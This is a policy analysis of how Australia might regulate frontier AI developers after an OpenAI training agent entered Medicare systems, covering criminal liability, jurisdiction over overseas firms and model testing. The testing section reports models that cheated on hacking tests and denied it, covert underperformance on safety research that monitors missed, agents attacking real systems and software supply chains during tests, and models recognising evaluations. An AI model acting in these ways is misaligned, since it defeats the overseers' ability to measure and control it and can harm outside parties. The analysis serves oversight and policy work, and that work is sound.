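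The law therefore gives developers an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because doing so makes them more likely to acquire guilty knowledge. Burke made much the same point when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes the lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no current offence covers AI harm "without human intent or negligence". The gap is wider than that for computer offences, because even a very careless company may have committed no crime. A new offence of failing to take reasonable steps would cover carelessness, but it should not cover harm that occurred despite proper care.

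Prosecution now looks very unlikely. According to the Guardian report summarised by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. *Australien prüft Strafrecht für unsichere KI-Modelle* (Schock, 2026), which wrongly dates the entry to September, reports that a letter to a parliamentary committee said the federal police had received no formal complaint and were not investigating. A new offence would almost certainly not apply to the June 2026 incident, since Australian parliaments rarely make criminal laws retrospective.

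### The "failure to prevent" offence and its origin in bribery law

The proposed offence would apply to a company responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has passed a law imposing liability on those terms.

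The idea comes from Britain's Bribery Act 2010 (葉, 2026, *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*). Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for bribes to foreign officials. Suppose an Australian mining company's overseas contractor bribes a customs officer to release equipment. Under the ordinary rules, prosecutors would have to prove that the company authorised or permitted the bribe, which is difficult if its managers took care not to ask. Under the newer offence, they need to prove only that the contractor paid the bribe for the company's benefit. The company is then guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery, such as background checks on contractors and audits of their payments.

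The AI version would need changes. Bribery is already a crime, so companies know what they have to prevent. A model has no intention or knowledge, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a crime, and 葉 observes that the Australian proposal would punish harmful results without requiring an underlying offence. Parliament would therefore have to define "harmful conduct". It could cover anything that would be an offence if a person did it knowingly, which would include the June entry but leave out many other harms, such as bad medical advice. A broad definition could criminalise almost any serious mistake by a chatbot, while one that required severe damage would exclude the incident that prompted the proposal.

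Parliament would also have to decide whether the company or the prosecution must prove its case on precautions. 葉 describes a company as liable unless it can show that it took enough precautions, which is how the bribery offence works. But the review's wording makes failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, which prosecutors would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. The choice could decide many cases, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and supervised its model.

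The government has not said what **reasonable steps** would mean. A court would probably compare how likely and serious the harm was with the cost and difficulty of preventing it. For an agent in training, the obvious precautions are to restrict which websites it can reach, monitor it while it runs and have a quick way to stop it. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI did none of these adequately in June, because the agent entered several government systems and the company took up to 54 days to find out. They could also point to OpenAI's better monitoring since then as a sign that it could have introduced it earlier.

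OpenAI could reply that a jury should judge it by what was known in June, and that a company with billions of runs cannot have a person watch each one. That defence will weaken for any developer. The review says warnings about such incidents had existed for months, and after the 2026 cases nobody can plausibly call an agent's escape onto other people's systems unforeseeable.

### Is criminal punishment worth adding?

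The best argument for the offence is that a company would no longer benefit from not knowing what its agent does, because failing to monitor the agent would count against the developer under a reasonable-steps test. The review similarly argues that regulation should make the incentives for safety as strong as the commercial incentives to build more capable models quickly.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. This argument supports prosecuting executives more than it supports the offence under consideration. A court cannot imprison a company, so a conviction would usually lead to another fine, though it could also damage the company's reputation and make it harder to win government contracts. To meet Walsh's objection, Parliament would have to make directors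 or managers personally liable too.

Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the government's interest but warned that it would be difficult to prove fault and to show that a harm was foreseeable. An Australian prosecutor would need records and witnesses from California, and might not be able to reproduce the model's behaviour.

A prosecution could also discourage companies from looking for past incidents. OpenAI found the June entry by searching its own records, and reported it without any clear legal duty to do so. Its lawyers might advise against such a search if the results could convict the company. The protections in the fourth recommendation could reduce this deterrent, but complete protection would let a careless company escape prosecution by confessing. A sensible compromise might be to treat prompt reporting as evidence that a company took reasonable steps, and to make concealment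 a separate offence.

Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be much more useful than criminal ones. Regulators have to prove a civil case only on the balance of probabilities, so they can act on weaker evidence. According to Dynamic Business, he compared this with workplace safety law, in which he said unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard can lead to criminal charges. But under Australian workplace safety law, even an ordinary failure to take reasonably practicable precautions is usually a crime, whether or not anybody is hurt, although the normal punishment is a fine. Workplace safety law is therefore a better precedent for the new offence than bribery law, because it punishes poor precautions even when nobody else has committed a crime.

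Santow is probably still right about which penalties a regulator would use more often. Criminal charges seem most suitable for a developer that knows its agents keep escaping and continues to run them, or that hides an incident. Current law might not cover even the first case, because a developer can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without intending a particular break-in.

### Analysis: what each of the four approaches would have changed

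These answers are inferences from the known facts. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny.

**Relying on existing laws** changed nothing, because those laws were already in force. A supporter of this option could now propose a technology-neutral fix, such as making it a crime to run any automated program while reckless about whether it will break into other people's computers. This would cover a badly controlled virus as well as an AI agent. But recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, so a company that had never considered the risk could still escape liability. The government could also have fixed the portal's weakness, which a criminal might have found first. CNA reports that on 29 September officials told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems,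 an instruction that required no AI law.

**A law on high-risk uses** would probably have made little difference. The tests in the 2024 guardrails applied mainly before release, and this model was not intended for release. The guardrails also did not clearly require a developer to warn an outside victim such as Services Australia.

**Duties on frontier developers** could have made the most difference, if they could bind a company whose model was still in training overseas. Security controls during development might have kept the agent away from the portal or revealed the entry within days. A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have moved OpenAI's email from 10 September to about 15 August. Services Australia could then have closed the weakness almost four weeks sooner, but better monitoring could have saved up to 54 days. Evaluation by the AI Safety Institute would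 have helped only if the institute had tested the prototype before OpenAI gave it internet access.

**Approval before deployment** could have helped only if OpenAI itself had needed a licence that limited internet access during training. Even then, a regulator might have hesitated to suspend the licence, because cutting off every Australian who used OpenAI's models would have caused far more disruption than the entry, which as far as anyone knows exposed nobody's personal records. The regulator would also need smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new releases until the company had improved its controls.

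## Whether Australian law can bind a developer overseas

A duty to control AI agents in a Californian laboratory is useful to Australia only if Parliament has the power to impose it, the law applies to the company, and a court can enforce its orders. Parliament almost certainly has the power. Australian courts and tribunals have applied Australian law to foreign technology companies, including one with no customers in the country. Enforcement is less certain and depends largely on whether the company has money or customers in Australia.

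### What the Constitution allows

The corporations power expressly covers "foreign corporations". In the Work Choices case of 2006, the High Court read this power broadly enough to let Parliament regulate most dealings between companies and their workers. A law on how an American company secures its AI models should also fall within the power.

Other powers cover developers that are not corporations. The communications power supports laws about online services, and the trade power covers sales from California to Brisbane. The external affairs power lets Parliament carry out treaties, and the High Court has held that it also covers things physically outside Australia. In 2006 the court relied on it to uphold a law against Australians abusing children overseas. Parliament could therefore probably make rules about a foreign training run even if a university or an individual conducted it.

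The limits on federal power matter more inside Australia than for developers overseas. The federal power over corporations does not cover an accounting partnership, for example. The High Court also does not let federal laws interfere too much with the states' ability to govern, which could protect some decisions about state hospitals and police. The states can regulate these uses of AI themselves, as New South Wales has done for workplaces. They can also refer their powers to the Commonwealth or pass matching laws, as they did to extend the Australian Consumer Law to businesses that are not companies. If a state law conflicts with a valid federal one, the federal law prevails.

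### Valve, Facebook and Clearview AI

Courts presume that a federal statute does not apply overseas unless Parliament indicates otherwise. Several statutes extend to foreign companies that "carry on business in Australia", but they do not define the phrase, so courts have had to define it.

**Valve** sells computer games from Washington State through its Steam service. It told customers they could not have refunds, although Australia's consumer guarantees sometimes entitled them to refunds. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Valve Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2017), Valve had about 2.2 million Australian accounts but no office, staff or subsidiary in the country. It did own three servers there and paid an Australian company tens of thousands of dollars a month to house them.

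The court held that Valve made its misleading statements in Australia because its customers read them there. It also thought Valve carried on business in Australia, since it dealt with many Australians and repeatedly delivered games from its local servers. Valve's contracts had their closest connection with the law of Washington State, but Australia's consumer guarantees still applied. Holding Redlich's *Australian consumer law* reports that the A$3 million penalty stood and that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

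On this reasoning, an American developer that told the Brisbane accounting firm that its agent never mixed up clients would have made that claim in Brisbane. It could not avoid Australian consumer law by choosing Californian law in the contract.

The Facebook case tested whether a company needed any equipment in Australia for Australian law to bind it. About 53 Australians installed a personality app called This Is Your Digital Life, which also collected information about some 311,000 of their Facebook friends. The app's developers let others use the information in political campaigns. When the privacy regulator sued, the American parent company argued that it served only North America and that its Irish subsidiary ran the platform for everyone else.

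In *Facebook Inc v Australian Information Commissioner* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia found an arguable case that Facebook Inc, the parent company, carried on business in Australia. It had installed and operated cookies, small files that track users, on Australians' devices. Chief Justice Allsop compared this to surgery by remote control, which takes place both where the surgeon is and where the patient is. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 305* (2022) concluded that a company could carry on business in Australia without a physical presence there.

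The ruling decided only that the regulator could serve court papers on the parent overseas. The High Court began hearing an appeal in March 2023 but withdrew permission for it the same day, after a change to the rules on serving papers. The case settled in December 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to a payment scheme of A$50 million without admitting liability. No court finally decided whether the parent had carried on business in Australia.

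Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had even less connection with Australia. It had no premises and earned nothing there, but its software copied photographs from Australian servers. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal thought this was enough for Australian law to apply, because the company repeatedly did something in Australia that supported its business, and no person had to be involved in each act (Smith, Bloch and colleagues, *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*, 2023).

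Until December 2022, the Privacy Act covered an overseas company only if it carried on business in Australia and had collected or held the information there. Copying an Australian's photograph from an overseas server did not count as collecting it in Australia, even if the website had an Australian domain name. Parliament removed the requirement that the information be collected or held in Australia. A company that carries on business in Australia now has an "Australian link", and the Act can cover how it handles personal information anywhere in the world. Smith and colleagues note that the change went further than intended, and that a government review proposed limiting the Act to information connected with Australia.

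The reasoning in the Clearview ruling would fit AI agents, which also act without a person directing each step. But the ruling depends on repeated acts, so a foreign laboratory with no other Australian dealings would probably not carry on business in Australia just because its agent broke into one server there. OpenAI almost certainly does carry on business there, because it sells subscriptions to Australians. The Privacy Act was still little use against it after the Medicare incident, because the agent apparently saw no personal information.

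The three rulings are also weaker precedents than they appear. The Valve judges did not need to decide whether the company carried on business in Australia, the Facebook finding was provisional, and the third ruling came from a tribunal, whose decisions do not bind courts. Allsop warned that the phrase "carrying on business in Australia" could have different effects under other laws. An AI Act that used the phrase without defining it would invite a long dispute over its meaning. Parliament could instead require a looser link, such as intended and actual consequences in Australia, according to an earlier ruling quoted in the Valve judgment.

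### X Corp and the refused worldwide order

The Online Safety Act applies to conduct outside Australia. A company can receive a removal notice even if it does not carry on business in Australia, as long as people there can see the material.

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney. The next day eSafety ordered X Corp, which owns the social media platform X, to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing a video of the attack. X Corp agreed to block the posts for Australian internet addresses, but people in Australia could still see the posts by using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. eSafety therefore asked for an order hiding the posts from everyone worldwide, and obtained a temporary one on 22 April.

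In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend that order. He accepted that the Act protected everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs, and that X could break it by acting or failing to act overseas. But he did not think the "reasonable steps" required by the Act included hiding posts from people with no connection to Australia. Requiring that would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, contrary to the respect that countries owe each other's authority. Parliament would have to say clearly that it wanted this.

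Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order. Kennett thought this was another reason to refuse it, because unenforceable orders can bring the courts into disrepute. eSafety dropped the case in June 2024.

The decision does not prevent Parliament from regulating a laboratory overseas. A duty to keep AI agents out of Australian computer systems, or to report a break-in, would protect Australia without controlling what the laboratory offers people elsewhere. A rule that no model could be released anywhere until Australia had tested it would be much closer to the order Kennett refused. Parliament should state that any duties it creates cover conduct overseas and unreleased models, so that a court does not have to infer it.

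eSafety had more success with a **transparency notice**. In February 2023 it asked Twitter how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later, and X argued that it did not have to comply with a notice sent to a company that no longer existed. The trial judge looked at the law of Nevada, which governed the merger, and found that X had inherited Twitter's regulatory obligations, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses court challenge*. X lost its appeal too. In eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said the judgment confirmed that Australian obligations survive a merger between foreign companies.

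X eventually admitted that it had left some questions unanswered and answered others incompletely. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) records that in May 2026, more than three years after the notice, X agreed to pay a penalty of A$650,000 and another A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. The maximum penalty was A$687,500. X had supplied the missing answers by May 2023, so the delay did less damage than it would if a regulator were waiting for information about a dangerous model. An AI Act could avoid part of this dispute by stating that a developer's duties pass to any company that takes over its models.

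### Collecting a fine and enforcing an order

An Australian court can most easily enforce a judgment against assets in Australia, such as a bank account, an office or money that local customers owe the developer. Collecting a fine in the United States is much harder. California's law on foreign money judgments, for example, does not cover fines or penalties. A customer who won compensation in Australia might have a better chance of collecting it in the United States than the Australian government would have of collecting a fine.

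The Clearview case shows that a regulator may gain little from winning an argument about jurisdiction. Clearview withdrew from the tribunal case in August 2023, before the tribunal could make orders. The regulator's original order to stop collecting images of people in Australia and delete those it had remained in force. According to the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024), later media reports raised questions about whether Clearview was complying, but the Privacy Commissioner decided against further action. She noted that the company had already faced investigations in at least three jurisdictions and an American class action. She did not say that enforcement was impossible, but a company with no Australian income had little to lose by ignoring the order.

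**Local subsidiaries** can help Australia enforce its law against an overseas parent, but only to a degree. Because the two companies are legally separate, a court cannot normally take the subsidiary's money to pay the parent's fine, though it might be able to take the parent's shares in the subsidiary. The company that signs contracts with Australians may also not be the one that trains the models, much as Facebook divided its business between California and Ireland. Parliament could address both problems by applying the duties to the whole corporate group and making any Australian subsidiary jointly liable for penalties.

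The government's review of the Medicare incident recommended encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage", as PM&C put it. Such investment would also give courts more assets to act against.

**Blocking** a service does not require an American court's help. Under the Online Safety Act, the Federal Court can order a company to stop providing an online service, or an internet provider to stop supplying connections, according to Clifford Chance's *eSafety reaching across borders* (2024). A similar power over AI services could cut off a developer's Australian revenue. But some customers would use VPNs to get around the block, and others would lose a service they relied on. Blocking an American chatbot also wouldn't stop the developer's AI agents from entering Australian systems, because that traffic doesn't have to pass through the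 chatbot's website.

**Duties on Australian deployers and cloud providers** would put pressure on a developer through its customers. Parliament could bar banks and government agencies from buying frontier models unless the developer had accepted Australia's safety duties. It could put the same condition on cloud companies that offer these models from data centres in Sydney. These organisations have assets and staff in Australia, so regulators could enforce the rule. A bank cannot inspect an overseas developer's laboratory, so it would be fairer for the regulator to publish a list of compliant developers and require the bank only to check it.

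### A representative in Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if their revenue or number of Korean users is large enough. The representative deals with the government on matters such as safety reports, and the law treats a representative's breach of its duties under the Act as the company's own. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), so the rule depends heavily on companies being willing to comply.

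The European Union also requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. It exempts many open-weight models, but not those that pose systemic risk.

A representative would give the regulator somewhere to send a notice and someone who must answer it. This would save time because regulators would not have to argue about how to serve papers overseas. It would not guarantee that a fine is paid, because a company could appoint a small consultancy with almost no money. The sponsor of a medical device has a stronger role because it is legally responsible for supplying the product. Australia could similarly make the representative liable for some breaches, or it could require a large developer to lodge a financial security that the regulator could draw on if a penalty went unpaid.

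OpenAI or Google could easily appoint a representative. Companies with few Australian customers are the most likely to refuse, and the hardest to punish if they do.

### Why open-weight models are harder to control

Suppose a laboratory in China publishes a model's parameters for free on an American website. A Melbourne software company downloads them, removes the safeguards and sells the modified model to Australian businesses. Someone in Hobart downloads the same parameters and runs the model on a home computer.

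Australian law can easily bind the Melbourne company. The company sells a product in Australia and has changed the model, so the law could reasonably give it a developer's duties as well as a supplier's. A regulator could fine the company or order it to stop selling. If the company runs the model on rented computers, the regulator could also go to the cloud provider.

An overseas laboratory that publishes a model for download may have no Australian customers, revenue or servers. Under the Valve and Clearview tests, it is doubtful that the laboratory carries on business in Australia merely because Australians can download its model. Parliament could extend the law to anyone who publishes a model that Australians can download, but a fine would still be difficult to collect. Blocking the download page would slow access only until someone copied the files to another site.

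The person in Hobart no longer needs the laboratory or a cloud provider once the model is on their computer. Courts can still punish them for using it to commit fraud or break into a network, but police would usually have to detect the crime first. Requiring every private user to register a downloaded model would be intrusive and almost impossible to police. It is better to regulate the online platforms that distribute models, as the existing eSafety standard does, especially if they have Australian businesses. But these platforms can control only future downloads from their own sites.

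For open-weight models, Australian law can do the most about commercial suppliers and harmful use. Control over the original release will usually depend on the country where the developer works.

### Four triggers applied to three cases

An AI Act needs a trigger, meaning the connection with Australia that makes the Act's duties apply. The table shows whether each of four possible triggers, on its own, would bind the original developer of a model trained overseas.

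| Trigger | Public chatbot | Open-weight model run locally | Unreleased model whose agent enters an Australian system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply in Australia | Yes, because the developer offers it to Australians | Uncertain if the developer only publishes a free download overseas | No, because nobody supplies the model in Australia |
| Use in Australia | Yes, if the law gives the developer duties when others use its model | Covers the user easily, but the developer only if the law says so | Probably not, because no Australian is using the model |
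| Training in Australia | No | No, though it could cover an Australian company that retrains the model | No |
| Effects in Australia | Yes, if it causes the kind of harm the law covers | Yes in principle, though enforcement may be impossible | Yes, once the agent enters the system |

**Supply** is the most practical trigger for commercial services because developers can see that it applies and withdraw if they do not want to comply. It also fits the government's approach in July, in which Mansour and colleagues saw a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

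A law that applies when a model is **used** in Australia covers banks and other deployers that a law that applies only to supply might miss, but it can be unfair to a developer that doesn't know where people are running its model.

**Training in Australia** gives the government the strongest practical control, because the computers are in its territory. The planned national standards will incorporate the government's existing expectations of data centres, according to Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*. But a company can avoid rules that depend on training in Australia by training elsewhere, as nearly all frontier developers now do.

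An **effects** trigger covers conduct overseas that causes harm in Australia. The Criminal Code already uses one for computer offences, which can apply when the result occurs in Australia even if the hacker acted elsewhere. But a duty that begins when an AI agent breaks into an Australian system comes too late to require better containment, and the developer cannot know before training that the break-in will happen. If any possible effect were enough to trigger the duty, Australia would be claiming authority over almost every powerful model in the world.

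A law limited to deployment would therefore not cover the unreleased model whose agent entered the Medicare portal. Counting the agent's activity inside an Australian server as "deployment" would greatly stretch the word's meaning, and the developer would still have no duties under the law until the agent reached the server.

Parliament can close much of this gap with a law that covers a developer and all its frontier models if it sells any frontier service in Australia, as a company-wide licence would. Because OpenAI sold subscriptions in Australia, such a law would have made it responsible for containing the prototype from the start of training.

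The November announcement seems to take this approach. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes duties for frontier developers "operating in Australia", including security controls throughout development and deployment. But the government has not defined "operating" or said whether controls during development would cover every model a company trains or only those it intends to offer Australians.

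A second trigger could cover developers that sell nothing in Australia. Any company that learned its agent had entered an Australian system would have to notify the Australian government. This would be a modest demand on a foreign company, and easier to defend internationally than requiring it to open its laboratory to Australian inspectors. A developer with no Australian assets could still ignore the duty, and Australia would then have to ask the developer's own government for help.

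## Whether Australia can test advanced models

If the November duties become law, frontier developers will have to let the AI Safety Institute assess their models. The institute is new and small. Britain's equivalent is far larger, but its testers have still had trouble with models that cheat and agents that attack outsiders during a test.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before anyone releases it or puts it to use. To find out whether a new model would let someone with little training break into a hospital's computer network, for example, testers would work through five steps, each needing different access.

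1. **Choose a risk.** The testers describe the attacker and the help the model might give. They don't need the model yet, but they do need to know what real attackers try. The AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, argued in 2024 that state testers have an advantage here because they can draw on national security expertise.
2. **Set a threshold.** They decide in advance what result would worry them, such as getting through a simulated hospital network in at least two of 20 attempts. They may need volunteers to show how far a beginner gets without the model.
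3. **Elicit the model's best performance.** They give the model tools, good instructions and plenty of computing time. They also need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, which only the developer can supply unless the model is open-weight.
4. **Test the safeguards.** They take the version meant for the public and try to get around its refusals and filters. This goes faster if the developer explains how the safeguards work and does not ban the testers' accounts.
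5. **Judge the result.** They need full records of each run, the developer's own test results and its plans for release. A model that can break into the hospital but refuses nearly every such request might be acceptable as a hosted service. It would not be as an open-weight model, because users could remove the refusals.

Testers can do a rough version of the fourth step with an ordinary customer account, but they need more access for the third. If the public model refuses to attack the hospital, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse.

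### The Australian institute and its British counterpart

The AI Safety Institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ayres and Charlton announced it in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promising technical assessments, published research, and advice on where laws needed updating. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefings released under freedom of information law, describes four teams. One tests models, and the others watch for emerging risks, advise agencies, and track whether regulators act on what the institute tells them.

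All four share A$29.8 million over four years (often reported as A$29.9 million), or about A$7.5 million a year. If each employee cost A$200,000 a year, that would pay for 37 people if none of it were spent on computing.

The department planned to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. On 25 May it still described the institute as "currently being established". By late July the institute had a general manager, according to Fraser, and it has since begun testing frontier systems. The recruitment post *Join the founding team* invited only Australian citizens to apply for the institute's first research and engineering jobs. This makes security clearances easier but excludes many people who have done this work before, most of whom are in Britain or the United States.

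The institute's agreements with frontier developers are voluntary, and it does not name the companies on its website or state there whether they provide models before release. The published work it highlights consists of joint exercises with other countries on testing models in different languages and testing AI agents for the risk that they leak data or commit fraud. The exercise on agents dates from July 2025, four months before ministers announced the institute. These exercises improve testing methods but do not establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

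| | Australia's AI Safety Institute | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual funding | About A$7.5 million | £66 million, or roughly A$130 million |
| Staff | Four teams, with no headcount in the released plans | More than 100 technical staff |
| Computing | Its own test systems, bought from its budget | Priority access to national computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| Head | General manager of a departmental branch | Director who was the Prime Minister's AI adviser |
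| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, but usually before release |
| Power to demand access | None | None |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute. Britain has about two and a half times Australia's population, so it spends roughly seven times as much per person. Its institute can also award more than £15 million in research grants, about as much as the Australian institute's four-year budget.

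Others share Fraser's view that the Australian institute should be better funded. Failure First, a blog on AI safety, reports a January 2026 survey in which 77% of 139 AI safety professionals recommended at least A$25 million a year, more than three times the actual figure. People in the field would probably want more money for it, but Britain's spending suggests that the amount they recommended was not excessive.

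### Can testers trust the results?

A model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

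In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described a test in which it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite precautions, the agent found the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Neither study shows that a model changed its behaviour because it recognised a test, but they make it risky to assume that models don't know when they are being tested.

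Cheating is a more immediate problem. In July the British institute reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute checked five frontier models, and that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. A model that finds the answers can look more skilled than it is, so testers have to read the records of what it did, which takes much longer than reading a score.

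Scores also depend on how much computing the testers let a model use. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changed both the agent's measured ability and how fast the most capable models seemed to be improving. In the hospital test, the model might fail all 20 attempts if given an hour but succeed in five if given a day. An institute with little money for computing is therefore likely to underestimate how dangerous a model is.

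The way testers describe a task can also affect the result. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) compared matched coding tasks presented either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capability research, while an earlier model showed almost no gap. Astra did not say it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. These were research tasks, not tests for dangerous abilities, so they don't prove that Astra would hold back in the hospital test. But testers who used only one description could get a score more than a third too low.

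**Testing can itself cause harm.** In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were involved. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the agents misused it in a few runs. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install.

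Companies have made similar mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Britain's AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, after several of the institute's teams had tightened internet access and set up live monitoring with help from the national cybersecurity agency. An Australian institute would need similar protections before it tested its first dangerous model, and its whole testing staff might be smaller than the group that did this work in Britain. It can draw on the Australian Signals Directorate's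 *Securing AI testing environments* and on the directorate itself, one of its technical partners.

### What a pass does and does not show

If a model passes the hospital test, the testers have learned that one version of it, with certain tools and a certain amount of computing, did not reach their chosen threshold. This is useful because a model that repeatedly fails to do the task, even with skilled help, is less worrying than one that succeeds. If a model clearly fails the test, the result can persuade its developer to delay the release or add safeguards.

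Passing a test provides little evidence about **rare behaviour**. If an agent breaks into an outside system once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a break-in to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Even a rate below one in 1,000 might be too high. OpenAI searched billions of past runs before it found the Medicare entry, and a fault that occurs once in a million runs would occur about 1,000 times in a billion.

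As with a licence, later updates and new tools can make a test result out of date, and so can a new way around the safeguards. In February 2026 the British institute published an automated method for defeating the best-defended systems. A regulator should therefore treat a pass as a reason to allow a release under supervision, and keep testing afterwards.

Tests still find things that developers and governments need to know. In September, for example, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Finding harmful behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than not finding it, because a single instance shows that the model is capable of it.

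### Tests that other countries are unlikely to run

A model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not vary much between countries, so Australia gains little by repeating a good British test. But foreign testers have no particular reason to check how well a model works in Australia.

A model trained mostly on American text could pass an American medical test and still give the wrong health advice in Australia. For example, first aid for an Australian snakebite means wrapping the whole limb firmly in a bandage and keeping it still, but American guidance generally advises against this kind of bandaging for bites from rattlesnakes and their relatives.

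The same goes for **law**. A sacked worker in Brisbane might read in a model's answer that employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as they usually can in the United States. The worker has only 21 days to bring an unfair dismissal claim, so a wrong answer could lose them the case.

Australia would also have to test models in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages. A model's safeguards may work less well in a language that was rare in its training data. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledges that AI has already spread harmful stereotypes about First Nations people and falsified their cultural property. Testers would need communities' permission to write the test questions, and some communities might not want the material published, because developers could then train models on it.

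Finally, testers could build copies of Australian infrastructure, such as an old government web portal or an electricity company's control system, and see whether an AI agent can break into them. They would need the operators' cooperation, and much of the work would have to be secret.

The health and legal tests are cheap because they require only an ordinary account. If a doctor paid A$200 an hour spent five minutes checking each of 2,000 answers, the checking would cost about A$33,000. The institute could run such tests on the day a model is released, without asking the developer for anything.

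### Four ways to get models tested

Given its budget, Australia would probably do best to use foreign test results for dangers that are much the same everywhere, and spend its own money on local tests and occasional checks of the foreign work. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Cost to the government | Independence | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia tests models itself | High | Strong, though developers control access to closed models | Slow until the institute has more staff |
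| Australia accredits private evaluators | Low, if developers pay | Weak, if developers also choose the evaluator | Fast, if enough evaluators exist |
| Australia recognises foreign results | Low | Strong against developers, but dependent on foreign governments | Fast, if those governments get access and share results |
| Independent experts work inside companies | Moderate | Depends on who employs them and for how long | Fastest for incidents |

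Testing everything in Australia would duplicate work that Britain already does with more than ten times the money. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because Australia's institute can download and study them without anyone's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing such models after their release would train Australian staff and give them some idea of what the closed models could already do, but it could not prevent the release.

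**Private evaluators**, like company auditors, may be lenient to keep a client. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee itself. The regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor evaluation, and there may not be enough evaluators to accredit. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of evaluation services, so Australia may be able to hire British firms.

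According to The Queenslander, Australia's parliamentary committee reached consensus on the October letter that proposed putting experts inside companies, although not all members agreed with the overall approach. Placing two experts at each of five companies would cost A$4 million a year, or A$400,000 per expert including rent in San Francisco. The total is more than half the institute's annual budget. The government might then hear about an event like the Medicare entry within a day of the company discovering it.

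Australia could keep such experts independent by employing them itself and rotating them, as the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the inspectors it stations at each nuclear power plant. The Commission moves its inspectors on after at most seven years, and Australia could rotate its experts more often. Unlike those inspectors, though, an Australian official would have no legal powers in a Californian laboratory, so the company would have to agree. The American government might also object to a foreign official seeing unreleased models.

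**Recognising foreign results** is the cheapest option and the one Australia is closest to adopting. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with Britain to share information and testing practices and do joint research. The overview does not mention sharing access to models or accepting each other's results. To rely on a British test, an Australian regulator would need the full report, including which version of the model the testers used and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. Britain would also need the developer's consent to pass on confidential details.

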